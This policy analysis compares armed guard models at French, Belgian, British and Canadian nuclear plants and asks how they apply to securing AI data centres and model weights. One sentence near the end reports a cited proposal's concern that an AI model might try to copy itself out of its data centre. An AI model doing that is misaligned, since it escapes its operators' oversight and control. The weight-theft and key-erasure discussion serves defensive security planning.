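When police have to travel to the site, the barriers must delay attackers until they arrive, so the designer has to plan for a slow journey rather than an average one. Police might reach the target within 25 minutes of the alarm on nine nights out of ten, but take 45 minutes on the tenth because of snow or an emergency elsewhere. Barriers that hold for 30 minutes would be enough nine times out of ten if attackers picked the night at random, but attackers can wait for snow or set off a bomb in the nearest town first. The barriers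 therefore need to hold for close to 45 minutes, whereas a team based on the site might need only five minutes to respond.

That much delay is more realistic for a storage hall than for a working reactor building. The casks typically weigh more than 100 tonnes, and staff rarely have to reach them quickly.

Bunn and Harrell (2014), in *Threat Perceptions and Drivers of Change in Nuclear Security Around the World*, are sceptical of off-site forces. They point out that in American force-on-force exercises, the mock attackers often need only a few minutes to reach a place where they could steal material or sabotage the plant. They want armed guards on site wherever a country keeps highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Their objection is convincing for a site with ordinary doors but weaker for one with concrete and steel barriers that would delay attackers for 45 minutes, since American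 plants have armed guards on site and presumably never needed barriers that strong.

Distance could become a bigger problem if companies build small reactors in remote places, as some plan to. NTI warns that such sites would have few responders nearby and might have to manage without outside help for long periods. If a Canadian operator used the 2025 exception to run a reactor at a remote mine without its own force, it would need barriers that could delay attackers for hours.

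### Who works at the gate

In all four countries, people outside the armed force handle at least some access control. French and Belgian plants use private contractors for this, and British operators employ unarmed guards. Armed duty and access control are least separate in Canada, where some officers only operate scanners but armed officers may also search vehicles.

Using armed officers to check badges is expensive, which is one reason to separate armed protection from routine guarding. The law is another, because companies in Belgium and Britain can hardly arm their guards at all. Canada and Spain allow companies to arm guards, and the two jobs are less clearly separated there.

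France does not fit the legal explanation neatly, because Orano arms its own guards but EDF's plants still keep the two jobs strictly separate.

### Change after a shock

France created its platoons after Greenpeace activists broke into nuclear sites in 2007. Canada required armed responders after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Belgium sent soldiers to its plants four months after the Paris attacks of November 2015.

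Bunn and Harrell found much the same pattern in other countries. In 2012 they surveyed 21 experts from 18 countries, mostly regulators and managers at sites with highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. The experts rated possible causes of changes in their country's security rules over the previous 15 years, from 0 (not important at all) to 4 (the dominant cause). Incidents abroad averaged 3.4. Incidents at home, security reviews and IAEA recommendations each averaged 2.4, while recommendations from other states averaged only 1.4.

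The answers for the four countries were:

| Rating from 0 to 4 | France | Belgium | United Kingdom | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents abroad, as a cause of change | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Incidents at home, as a cause of change | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Operators' concerns about cost and other effects, as an obstacle | 2 | No rating | 2 | 4 |
| Change in guard numbers, training and equipment | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

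The zero for France is surprising, because Pompili attributes the platoons to break-ins there. The expert may have been thinking of the rules for plutonium, or may not have counted protesters with banners as a security incident.

Belgium's zero for guards makes more sense. The Belgian expert said the public was reluctant to let private guards carry guns, because many people thought only officials should have them. The government avoided this objection four years later by sending soldiers.

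These ratings deserve some caution, because each of the four countries is represented by a single anonymous expert, who in many cases was judging a system that he or she helped to run. Bunn and Harrell questioned three experts from Russia, who rated "waiting for international processes" as an obstacle at 0, 1 and 4, so a different Belgian or Canadian might have given quite different answers. The averages are more reliable, but Bunn and Harrell suspect that experts were more likely to take part if their country had made progress. All but four of the experts said that their country's rules had become "much more stringent".

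Several changes did not follow a shock. Britain took its nuclear police away from the UKAEA as part of a wider reorganisation of the nuclear industry. Ontario Power Generation replaced the Durham police with its own staff without an attack prompting the change, and Belgium's later changes of force mostly resulted from police shortages. Shocks seem to explain when a country strengthens its armed force better than they explain whom it employs.

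### Who pays and who has the staff

Operators often pay for the state forces that guard their plants. EDF pays for the French gendarmes, British operators for the CNC, and Spanish operators for the Guardia Civil units. Belgium may now be an exception, because its government has not made clear who pays for the current soldiers.

Operators who have to pay for security have a reason to resist improvements. Experts surveyed by Bunn and Harrell rated operators' concerns about the cost and other effects of new measures as the most important obstacle, although the average rating was only 2.0 out of 4. The Canadian expert gave a rating of 4, and the French and British experts each gave 2. Canadian operators may feel the cost more because they employ their guards directly, but three ratings are not enough to show this.

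A guard force can be short of recruits even when the plant operator helps pay for it. Belgium expected Engie to help pay for the DAB, but soldiers eventually returned because the DAB could not recruit enough people. The French platoons have lasted since 2009, probably in part because the gendarmerie can post people to a plant instead of recruiting separately for each plant.

Staffing problems have slowed changes in Britain and Canada but not reversed them. Britain's Civil Nuclear Constabulary is short of places to train its officers with firearms, and Ontario Power Generation took about four years to replace the police. Soldiers arrive faster, but the defence minister can withdraw them when the army needs them elsewhere.

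### What the Nuclear Security Index measures

The best-known international comparison is the Nuclear Security Index, which NTI has published since 2012. The 2023 edition, compiled by the research company Economist Impact (2023), ranks 22 countries on protecting weapons-usable material from theft, and 46 countries and Taiwan on protecting nuclear facilities from sabotage. Scores are out of 100.

On-site physical protection is worth five raw points. A country gets one for requiring physical protection, one for on-site security reviews, one for having a design basis threat, and up to two for tests and assessments. Response is worth eight raw points, only one of them for armed response. The others cover areas such as emergency plans, police training and coordination.

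The researchers then weight these points, and the armed force almost disappears. In the theft ranking, response counts for 12 per cent of a category that makes up 27 per cent of the total. One point out of eight is therefore worth about 0.4 of the final 100:

**100 × 0.27 × 0.12 × 1/8 ≈ 0.4**

By the same method, orderly transfers of political power are worth about 0.8, twice as much. This may be reasonable for an index of national conditions, since a country in political chaos will struggle to protect anything. But a high score is very little evidence of how well the armed personnel can protect a plant. The armed response question is also all or nothing, so gendarmes and company guards earn the same score, as do a force of ten and a force of fifty.

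Economist Impact scored countries mainly on their laws and regulations because it could not inspect individual sites. It assumed that countries with good rules are more likely to have good security. That is plausible, but Pelindaba had cameras and a patrol, and the camera operators reported nothing. Rules that state a goal rather than a measure are also hard to score. Canada's new regulations require a "sufficient number" of officers, and a researcher cannot tell from the published text whether a plant has enough.

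Secrecy also affects the scores. Economist Impact sent its draft results to 49 countries and areas, and 26 replied officially, including Belgium, Britain and Canada but not France. When a secretive country did not reply, the researchers gave it a zero or used an indirect measure, such as the sophistication of the country's military operations for sites that the military protects. A low score can therefore mean that a country has poor security or just that it publishes little.

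NTI's headline finding in 2023 has the same ambiguity. NTI reported that the median score of the countries with weapons-usable material fell by 2.5 points, the first fall in the index's history. Eleven of these countries also scored lower on "international assurances", which include publishing regulations and inviting foreign reviewers. Part of the decline may therefore reflect less openness rather than any change in the guards.

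Some critics dispute the NTI ranking's method. *The Problems with the NTI Ranking on Nuclear Security*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, argues that involving a famous research firm and a panel of eminent experts does not put a methodology beyond question. That is fair, although Economist Impact publishes its weights and lets readers change them.

According to NTI, the 2026 edition gives extra credit to countries whose rules require regular testing of security plans and systems. This is an improvement, since testing is closer to performance than a written law is, but countries get the credit for requiring tests, whatever the results.

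### What peer reviewers can see

The IAEA's reviewers can get much closer to the guards through its International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS), which sends foreign experts to examine a country's rules and visit some of its sites. The service began in 1995. *Nuclear Security Briefing Book* (Bowen, Cottee and colleagues, 2016) describes its aim as a more standardised use of INFCIRC/225.

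In the Harvard Gazette's *Our nuclear insecurity* (2014), Matthew Bunn contrasted such visits, which need an invitation, with the IAEA's checks against the spread of nuclear weapons. Treaties give the agency a legal right to carry out those checks, but not to inspect security.

The IAEA has carried out more than 100 IPPAS missions since 1996, over half of them since it published Revision 5 in 2011. But only a third of the countries with nuclear material or facilities have asked for one in the past five years, according to NTI. In *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities*, Holgate (2025) counts three missions in 2024, compared with five or six a year before the pandemic. NTI's index covers Taiwan and 47 countries with facilities that saboteurs might attack. At three missions a year, the IAEA would need about 16 years to visit each country once.

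A peer review is good at finding a missing plan, a badly placed sensor or an agreement that nobody has practised. Reviewers can draw on experience from their own countries and may see documents that index researchers cannot. But they stay for a short time and do not stage mock attacks, so they cannot measure how often the response force would defeat attackers. The IAEA does not publish a ranking of the countries it visits, and the host government largely controls what the public learns. The reviewers who praised France's system in 2018 were not claiming that gendarmes were better than British police or Canadian company guards.

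Exercises come closer to answering that question, if someone independent runs them. NTI recommends that the unit in charge of performance tests be separate from the one that operates the security system. Britain comes closest of the four countries, because ONR judges the exercises. Bunn and Harrell found that only a few countries required realistic force-on-force exercises.

### Why no public study picks a winner

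To compare the four models, a researcher would need to know how many responders are on duty, what attack they prepare for, how long the barriers hold and how the exercises went. Governments keep most of this secret and may also have concealed some failed plots.

Even if everything were published, there would be too few attacks to study. Suppose one kind of force defeats 90 per cent of attacks and another defeats 70 per cent, a difference any government would care about. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need to observe about 60 attacks on each kind of force to have a good chance of detecting that difference. Far fewer attacks than that have happened.

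The countries also differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of their guards. If French plants suffered fewer successful attacks than Canadian ones, the gendarmes might be the reason, but so might thicker walls, better intelligence, stricter gun laws or luck. Even within one country, the effects can be hard to separate, because governments sometimes strengthen the fences and the guard force at the same time.

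Belgium came close to providing a fair comparison of soldiers and police in the year from May 2023, when soldiers guarded Doel and police guarded Tihange. The two plants had the same operator, regulator and national laws. An independent team could have run the same mock attacks at both and compared the results. The comparison would have been rough, because the buildings are different and one year would allow only a few exercises, but it would have been better than anything now public.

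Regulators could publish more without helping attackers. Bunn and Harrell suggest releasing the share of sites that do well in inspections and tests, and NTI wants regulators and operators to include assessments of security performance in their annual reports. If France, Belgium and Canada published overall grades for their exercises, as Britain does, and all four countries explained what a pass required, outsiders could at least see which forces meet their own country's standard.

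## Which lessons hold for AI data centres

Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports that some former American officials, lawyers and people in the industry think data centres may need security closer to that of nuclear plants. The idea is most plausible for frontier AI compute, the data centres and chips that companies use to train and run the most capable AI models. Many of these sites hold model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model.

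### What attackers could want

An attacker might want to copy the weights, tamper with the machines, destroy them or take over the site.

Someone who steals a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the operator may not notice. The thief needs only one copy, whereas a bomb-maker needs kilograms of plutonium. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that thieves could then remove the model's safeguards. It found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because most AI companies do not have to report security incidents. OpenAI, for example, chose not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023, according to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*.

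Tampering is slower and quieter. An intruder could plant a device that records passwords or lets attackers in later, or a supplier could build one into a circuit board before it reaches the site.

Attackers may be able to destroy computing capacity without entering the building, since computers stop without power and cooling. Generators and substations are often outside, like the exposed safety equipment at Zaporizhzhia. Experts told Axios that US national security agencies have little spare capacity to replace what they lose (*Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*, 2026).

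Armed groups can also seize a data centre. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research institute RAND, gives this and the attack on a nuclear power plant in Ukraine as its two examples of a "military takeover".

### The attacks of 2026

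On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, calls this the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure. Banking, payments and other services failed. An Iranian news agency then published a list of "legitimate targets" that included Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

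A missile then hit a state bank's data centre in Tehran on 11 March, and a drone reportedly struck an Amazon site in Bahrain on 1 April, according to an account from Georgia Tech. Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai the next day. The digital rights group SMEX reported that Amazon expected full repairs to take months. By October, the countries where data centres had been struck included Russia and Ukraine, according to *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026). The trade publication DCD reported in *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia* that a site in Vladimir was hit during a drone attack.

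Attackers in the United States have used cruder methods. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) reports that protesters and anti-AI groups have thrown homemade explosives at generators and other outdoor equipment.

Armed guards at the gate could not have stopped the drones and missiles, though they might have caught someone throwing a homemade bomb. The case most like the attack that nuclear response forces train for is an older one in Chicago, which RAND lists as an "armed break-in". Thieves incapacitated the guard and took thousands of dollars' worth of servers. It was the fourth break-in at the site in two years. The thieves seem to have wanted the equipment rather than the data on it.

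### How companies guard the sites now

Data centre owners mostly decide for themselves how much physical security to buy. Contractors supply guards, cameras, fences and biometric checkpoints, and a few sites have robot dogs. In the IAEA's terms, a typical data centre probably has guards on site and relies on the local police as its response force, as Belgian nuclear plants did before 2016.

The Security Industry Association (2025) found that physical protection often gets 5 per cent or less of the construction budget, and sometimes less than 1 per cent at the largest companies. Its members sell security equipment, so they have an interest in calling this too little. But the association also reports, plausibly, that companies switch on one hall while builders are still working on the next, which puts running servers beside a construction site full of temporary workers.

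American law does not require background checks for everyone with access to an AI data centre, according to the American Security Project. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing private standards work well for ordinary data centres but do not define model weights or training runs as things to protect, so AI companies have to improvise.

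### What RAND and later proposals ask for

RAND's 2024 report identified 38 ways to steal an AI model's weights, seven of which involve physical access. It also described five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which might stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Guarding |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic hackers | Guarded data centres, with entry only for authorized people |
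| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Guarded or locked at all times, with frequent sweeps for intruders |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | People and digital systems on every access route, at all times |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Multiple armed guards at all times |

RAND does not say how many armed guards SL5 needs, who should employ them or how fast they should respond. The report covers only the theft of model weights, not attempts to blow up the building.

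*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns the top level into a draft standard, written with advice from security staff at several AI companies. Under the draft, companies would keep their most sensitive computers in sealed rooms built to the American government's rules for secret intelligence. Double doors would admit people one at a time, and nobody could be inside alone. The draft repeats the government's time limits for responding to an alarm, which are 5 minutes if the secret material is out in the open and 15 if it is locked in an approved container. These facility rules do not mention an armed force or specify who would respond, so a nuclear regulator would have many questions about them.

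The draft's construction rules depend on whether a company is worried only about theft or also about sabotage. This resembles the IAEA's graded approach, except that the company chooses which threats to guard against.

Other recent work has concentrated on technology. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that companies could build SL5 sites with proven technology if the sites run only finished models and accept restrictions such as limited connections and fixed software. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for hardware that itself prevents anyone from extracting the weights. Defence against open attack has received less attention. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists it as a research question and suggests a data centre in a bunker as one possibility.

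### Where the timing inequality fits

The basic rule for a nuclear response force is that it must arrive before the attackers finish. This rule applies to only some attacks on a data centre.

| Attacker's aim | Must someone be on site? | When it is too late | Would erasing the keys help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights | No | When a readable copy leaves | Yes, if staff do it early enough |
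| Tamper with hardware | Not if a supplier did it earlier | When the operator trusts the machine again | A little |
| Destroy capacity | No, a drone can do it | When the equipment breaks | No |
| Seize the site | Yes | When the attackers can run the model | For the model, but not for the chips |

The rule fits saboteurs on foot best. They have to cross a fence, break into a building and place explosives, and responders have to reach them before they finish. A successful attack would have less severe consequences than one on a reactor, because ruined chips do not contaminate a region and companies can move some of their work elsewhere, as Amazon advised its customers to do in March 2026.

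An alarm that comes too late to catch the intruder is still useful against tampering, because the operator can remove and inspect every machine the intruder might have touched. In nuclear sabotage, a late alarm may sound only after the reactor's pumps have stopped.

Model weights fit the rule poorly because a hacker can copy them from another continent. An intruder with full use of a 10-gigabit-per-second line could send out a 2-terabyte model in about 27 minutes without any guard seeing it. RAND's remedy at SL4 is to limit outgoing data in the hardware itself, for example to 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year, so that copying all of them would take 20 years.

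If companies adopt such limits, physical security will matter more, because a thief who cannot get the weights out over the network has to bribe someone or come to the building. Thiergart and colleagues would also require companies to carry large transfers between their most secure rooms on encrypted physical media, which thieves could steal in transit. The nuclear comparison should therefore become more useful as AI companies get better at computer security, though this is an inference that appears in neither proposal.

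### Erasing the keys

Operators can encrypt stored weights and keep the key only inside secure hardware. If attackers break in, staff can make the file useless by erasing the key, but nobody can make plutonium useless during a break-in.

In a hypothetical data centre, thieves want to steal the storage drives and the hardware that holds the key. After crossing the fence, they need 3 minutes to get into the building and 4 more to get through the door of the server hall. They then take 3 minutes to load the equipment and 5 to get back out through the fence, for a total of 15 minutes. Alarm staff need 1 minute to assess an alarm. After that, an on-site team takes 4 minutes to arrive and the police take 20.

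Without key erasure, somebody has to stop the thieves before they leave. With it, two employees have to agree to erase the key, which takes them another minute, and the hardware does the rest in seconds. They have to finish before the thieves reach the machines:

**assessment time + decision time + erasure time < time for thieves to reach the machines**

| First alarm | On-site team (5 min) | Police (21 min) | Key erasure (about 2 min) |
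|---|---|---|---|
| At the fence | 10 min to spare | 6 min late | 5 min to spare |
| At the building wall | 7 min to spare | 9 min late | 2 min to spare |
| At the server hall door | 3 min to spare | 13 min late | 2 min late |

If the alarm goes off at the fence or the wall, employees have time to erase the encryption key, and the thieves leave with drives they cannot read. The model is then protected even if the police arrive long after the thieves have gone, a delay that would be a disaster at a plutonium store. An alarm at the hall door gives employees too little time, so the hardware would have to erase the key by itself when someone opens or unplugs it.

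If the same people bring explosives and need 3 minutes in the hall to place them, they finish 10 minutes after crossing the fence, whether or not the key is erased. An on-site team alerted at the fence arrives 5 minutes before they finish, and the police arrive 11 minutes after.

The numbers are invented, and real thieves would look for ways around the switch. Chips hold weights in readable form while running, so the system must also clear the chips or cut their power. Even then, the weights may not disappear immediately, because attackers can freeze some memory chips with liquid nitrogen and recover their contents. RAND noted in 2024 that the security features of AI chips did not yet protect against physical attack, and Thiergart and colleagues found in 2026 that commercial designs still excluded it from the threats they were meant to stop.

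RAND also warns that encryption alone does not stop an attacker with physical access. An intruder who sets off no alarm can plant a device and wait for a legitimate user to unlock the weights. If a hacker has already copied the weights in readable form, staff cannot undo the theft by erasing the key.

Staff also have to be willing to press the button. At Pelindaba, two camera operators failed to report a picture of intruders, though they had nothing to lose by reporting it. An employee who has to halt a major AI service at night will be tempted to wait. If the site holds the only copy of the model, erasure also destroys something that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The company therefore needs another copy elsewhere with its own key, and thieves may attack that site instead. Pranksters or saboteurs could also stage a break-in to make the operator shut down its own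 service.

### What a nuclear site has that a data centre lacks

An armed force at a nuclear plant is part of a legal system that took decades to build. The operator needs a licence and can lose it. The owner of an American data centre needs permission to build and a power supply, but no comparable licence to hold model weights that a foreign state would like to steal.

The state also sets the threat that a nuclear site has to defeat. The closest counterpart for AI is in the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, which describes an operation with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to 1 billion dollars. That description covers spies and hackers, so a security manager cannot tell from it whether to expect three people with pistols or a dozen with explosives. A company that finds it too demanding can also ignore it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level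 5 Taskforce* says that leading AI companies do not reach SL5 and, on present trends, probably won't before AI can automate AI research.

No regulator tests the responders either. RAND wants companies at SL4 to have a team with experience of foreign intelligence services attack their physical security. This is a good idea, but the company hires the testers and can keep the results private. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies tell the government how they protect weights and that auditors inspect data centres. The American Security Project wants minimum federal standards for physical security. Either proposal could be a start, but neither includes an annual exercise in front of an inspector who can reject the security plan.

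The hardest feature of nuclear security to reproduce at an AI data centre is a public danger that plainly justifies lethal force. An officer who shoots someone about to disable a reactor's cooling can argue that the shooting protected people living downwind, whereas someone carrying a hard drive out of a data centre poses no immediate threat to life.

Stolen weights might still lead to deaths later, if the thieves used the model to attack hospitals or develop a weapon. Plutonium is similar, since a thief would also have to do a lot of work before using it to destroy a city. But governments agree about what plutonium can do and have treaties about it. They do not yet agree about AI models, so a court would have to judge how dangerous the particular model was at the time.

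The option of erasing the encryption keys further weakens the case for shooting. If two employees can make the drives worthless in two minutes, a lawyer will ask why the officer needed to fire. This is an inference from the general law on force, which no court seems to have applied to model weights. Guards could still defend themselves and the staff against people with guns.

### Company guards with guns

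A country that chose the Canadian model would need a law that lets a data centre company arm its employees, as well as rules on training, arrest and complaints. Britain and Belgium would have to change long-standing policy, while Canada and Spain could extend the exceptions they already make for nuclear sites.

At Canadian nuclear costs, the company would pay about 7.2 million Canadian dollars a year to keep ten armed people on duty around the clock. The country would also need a regulator that could reject a weak security plan.

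Company guards would also be potential insiders. Thiergart and colleagues would let only people with the highest clearance enter the most secure rooms without an escort. A response force cannot wait for an escort during a server theft, so its members would need either that clearance or an emergency exception like the one Canada makes for outside police. If the operator uses an exception, it should inspect the room afterwards, because a spy could start a small emergency to enter with the responders.

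### Britain's nuclear police

Britain is the most realistic place for an armed public force to guard data centres. In September 2024 the government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, a category that also includes energy and water. The Energy Act 2023 lets the CNC work outside the nuclear industry with the energy secretary's approval, as it does at the gas sites.

Ministers could therefore send existing armed officers to a data centre without creating a new force. This is an inference from reading the designation and the Act together, although they had separate purposes. Under the designation, the government promises help in preparing for and recovering from incidents. The designation does not create a licence, define the attacker that sites must guard against, or arm anyone.

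Funding would need more work, and would probably require a contract with the data centre or a new legal power to charge it. The gas sites are a better guide than Sellafield to the likely cost, at almost £6 million a year each, and to the officers' job. Officers have a more limited role at the gas sites, which suits a data centre because its equipment is expensive but poses no radiation risk.

A data centre also has no equivalent of ONR to approve the number of officers. Britain has been considering new cybersecurity rules for data centres, and Parliament could add physical security to them. Unless it does, the company and the police would negotiate the number between themselves.

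The CNC would also have to find enough officers. Closing nuclear sites may free some for a few years, but the energy secretary would have to be sure that guarding a data centre did not leave a plutonium store short of officers.

### Gendarmes and soldiers

France could station a gendarmerie platoon at a data centre and charge the owner for it. The government would need an order creating the unit, a contract for reimbursement and a plan for who takes command in an attack. At the 2018 rate for nuclear plants, the owner would pay about 4.4 million euros a year. A country without a gendarmerie would first have to create one, which a few data centres would not justify.

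Unlike EDF, the owner of an AI data centre would probably be a private company, and perhaps a foreign one. RUSI asks whether governments should require physical protection at foreign-owned data centres, and what the owners should owe in return. American Security Project points out that no legal framework defines what the United States would have to do for American-linked sites abroad. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* announces a series of papers on such questions.

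The host government might itself want the weights. RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to protect them in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. EDF doesn't have this worry about French gendarmes, but an American company might reasonably hesitate to give fifty foreign gendarmes a floor plan. It could keep the encryption keys in another country, but the gendarmes could still seize the chips.

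Soldiers would be the fastest to deploy. A host country would need an agreement between its army and police, like Belgium's, with clear rules on when soldiers may shoot, money from the defence budget or the company, and a date for them to leave, which Belgium got wrong.

Of these forces, only soldiers with air defence weapons could help protect the sites in the Gulf from drones. But their presence may make a data centre look more like a military target. The law of war gives nuclear power stations special protection that does not cover data centres. RUSI explains that an enemy may lawfully attack a site that does both civilian and military work if, among other conditions, the military benefit outweighs the harm to civilians. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) notes that the Pentagon uses the same cloud companies as banks and taxi apps, so many commercial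 sites already have this problem.

### Whether the money would be better spent elsewhere

Cost is a weak objection to armed police at the largest sites. If a campus costs £10 billion to build, spending £6 million a year on them equals 0.06 per cent of the construction cost annually.

The number of sites is a strong objection to guarding every data centre. Companies had nearly 3,000 under construction or planned in the United States in late 2025, according to Axios. Keeping ten armed officers on duty at each at all times would require about 150,000 people, more than a hundred times as many as the CNC has. Any government that wanted armed protection would need something like the IAEA's categories, so that a site holding the weights of a leading model got more protection than one storing personal photos.

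Critics can also object that public officers should not guard private profits. Nuclear operators answer this by paying the full cost, and AI companies could do the same. But adding officers takes time even when someone else pays for them, as Belgium found, and a town might feel that it needs the available officers more than a technology company does. It might feel this more strongly if they spent their time arresting local people who never wanted the data centre.

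The best argument against armed guards is that insiders and hackers are the larger threat. Industry surveys cited by American Security Project found five times as many breaches by insiders as by outsiders. This figure measures frequency, not damage, but it agrees with the nuclear record on insiders. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that an employee can give away some valuable research methods in a short conversation, without taking a drive. Thiergart and colleagues add a kind of insider that no nuclear plant has, an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the data centre.

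Defenders of physical security can reply that thieves choose the easiest route. RAND makes this point about all its categories, arguing that strong protection against hackers does not make up for an unlocked door. Rajic (2026), in *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too*, also wants policymakers to consider protecting the buildings.

Hacking still looks like the cheaper way to steal weights from most companies, so they should probably spend next on limits to outgoing data, control of encryption keys, vetting and a rule against working alone. Several of these also help against intruders. Stronger doors and a rehearsed agreement with the local police come next, because they are cheap and allow time to erase the keys. A permanent armed team makes sense only at a site where attackers on foot could do serious damage before the police arrived, and where erasing the keys would not prevent it.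 Few data centres are likely to meet that test today. Those that do will need barriers and trained responders, and companies should plan for both before construction starts.
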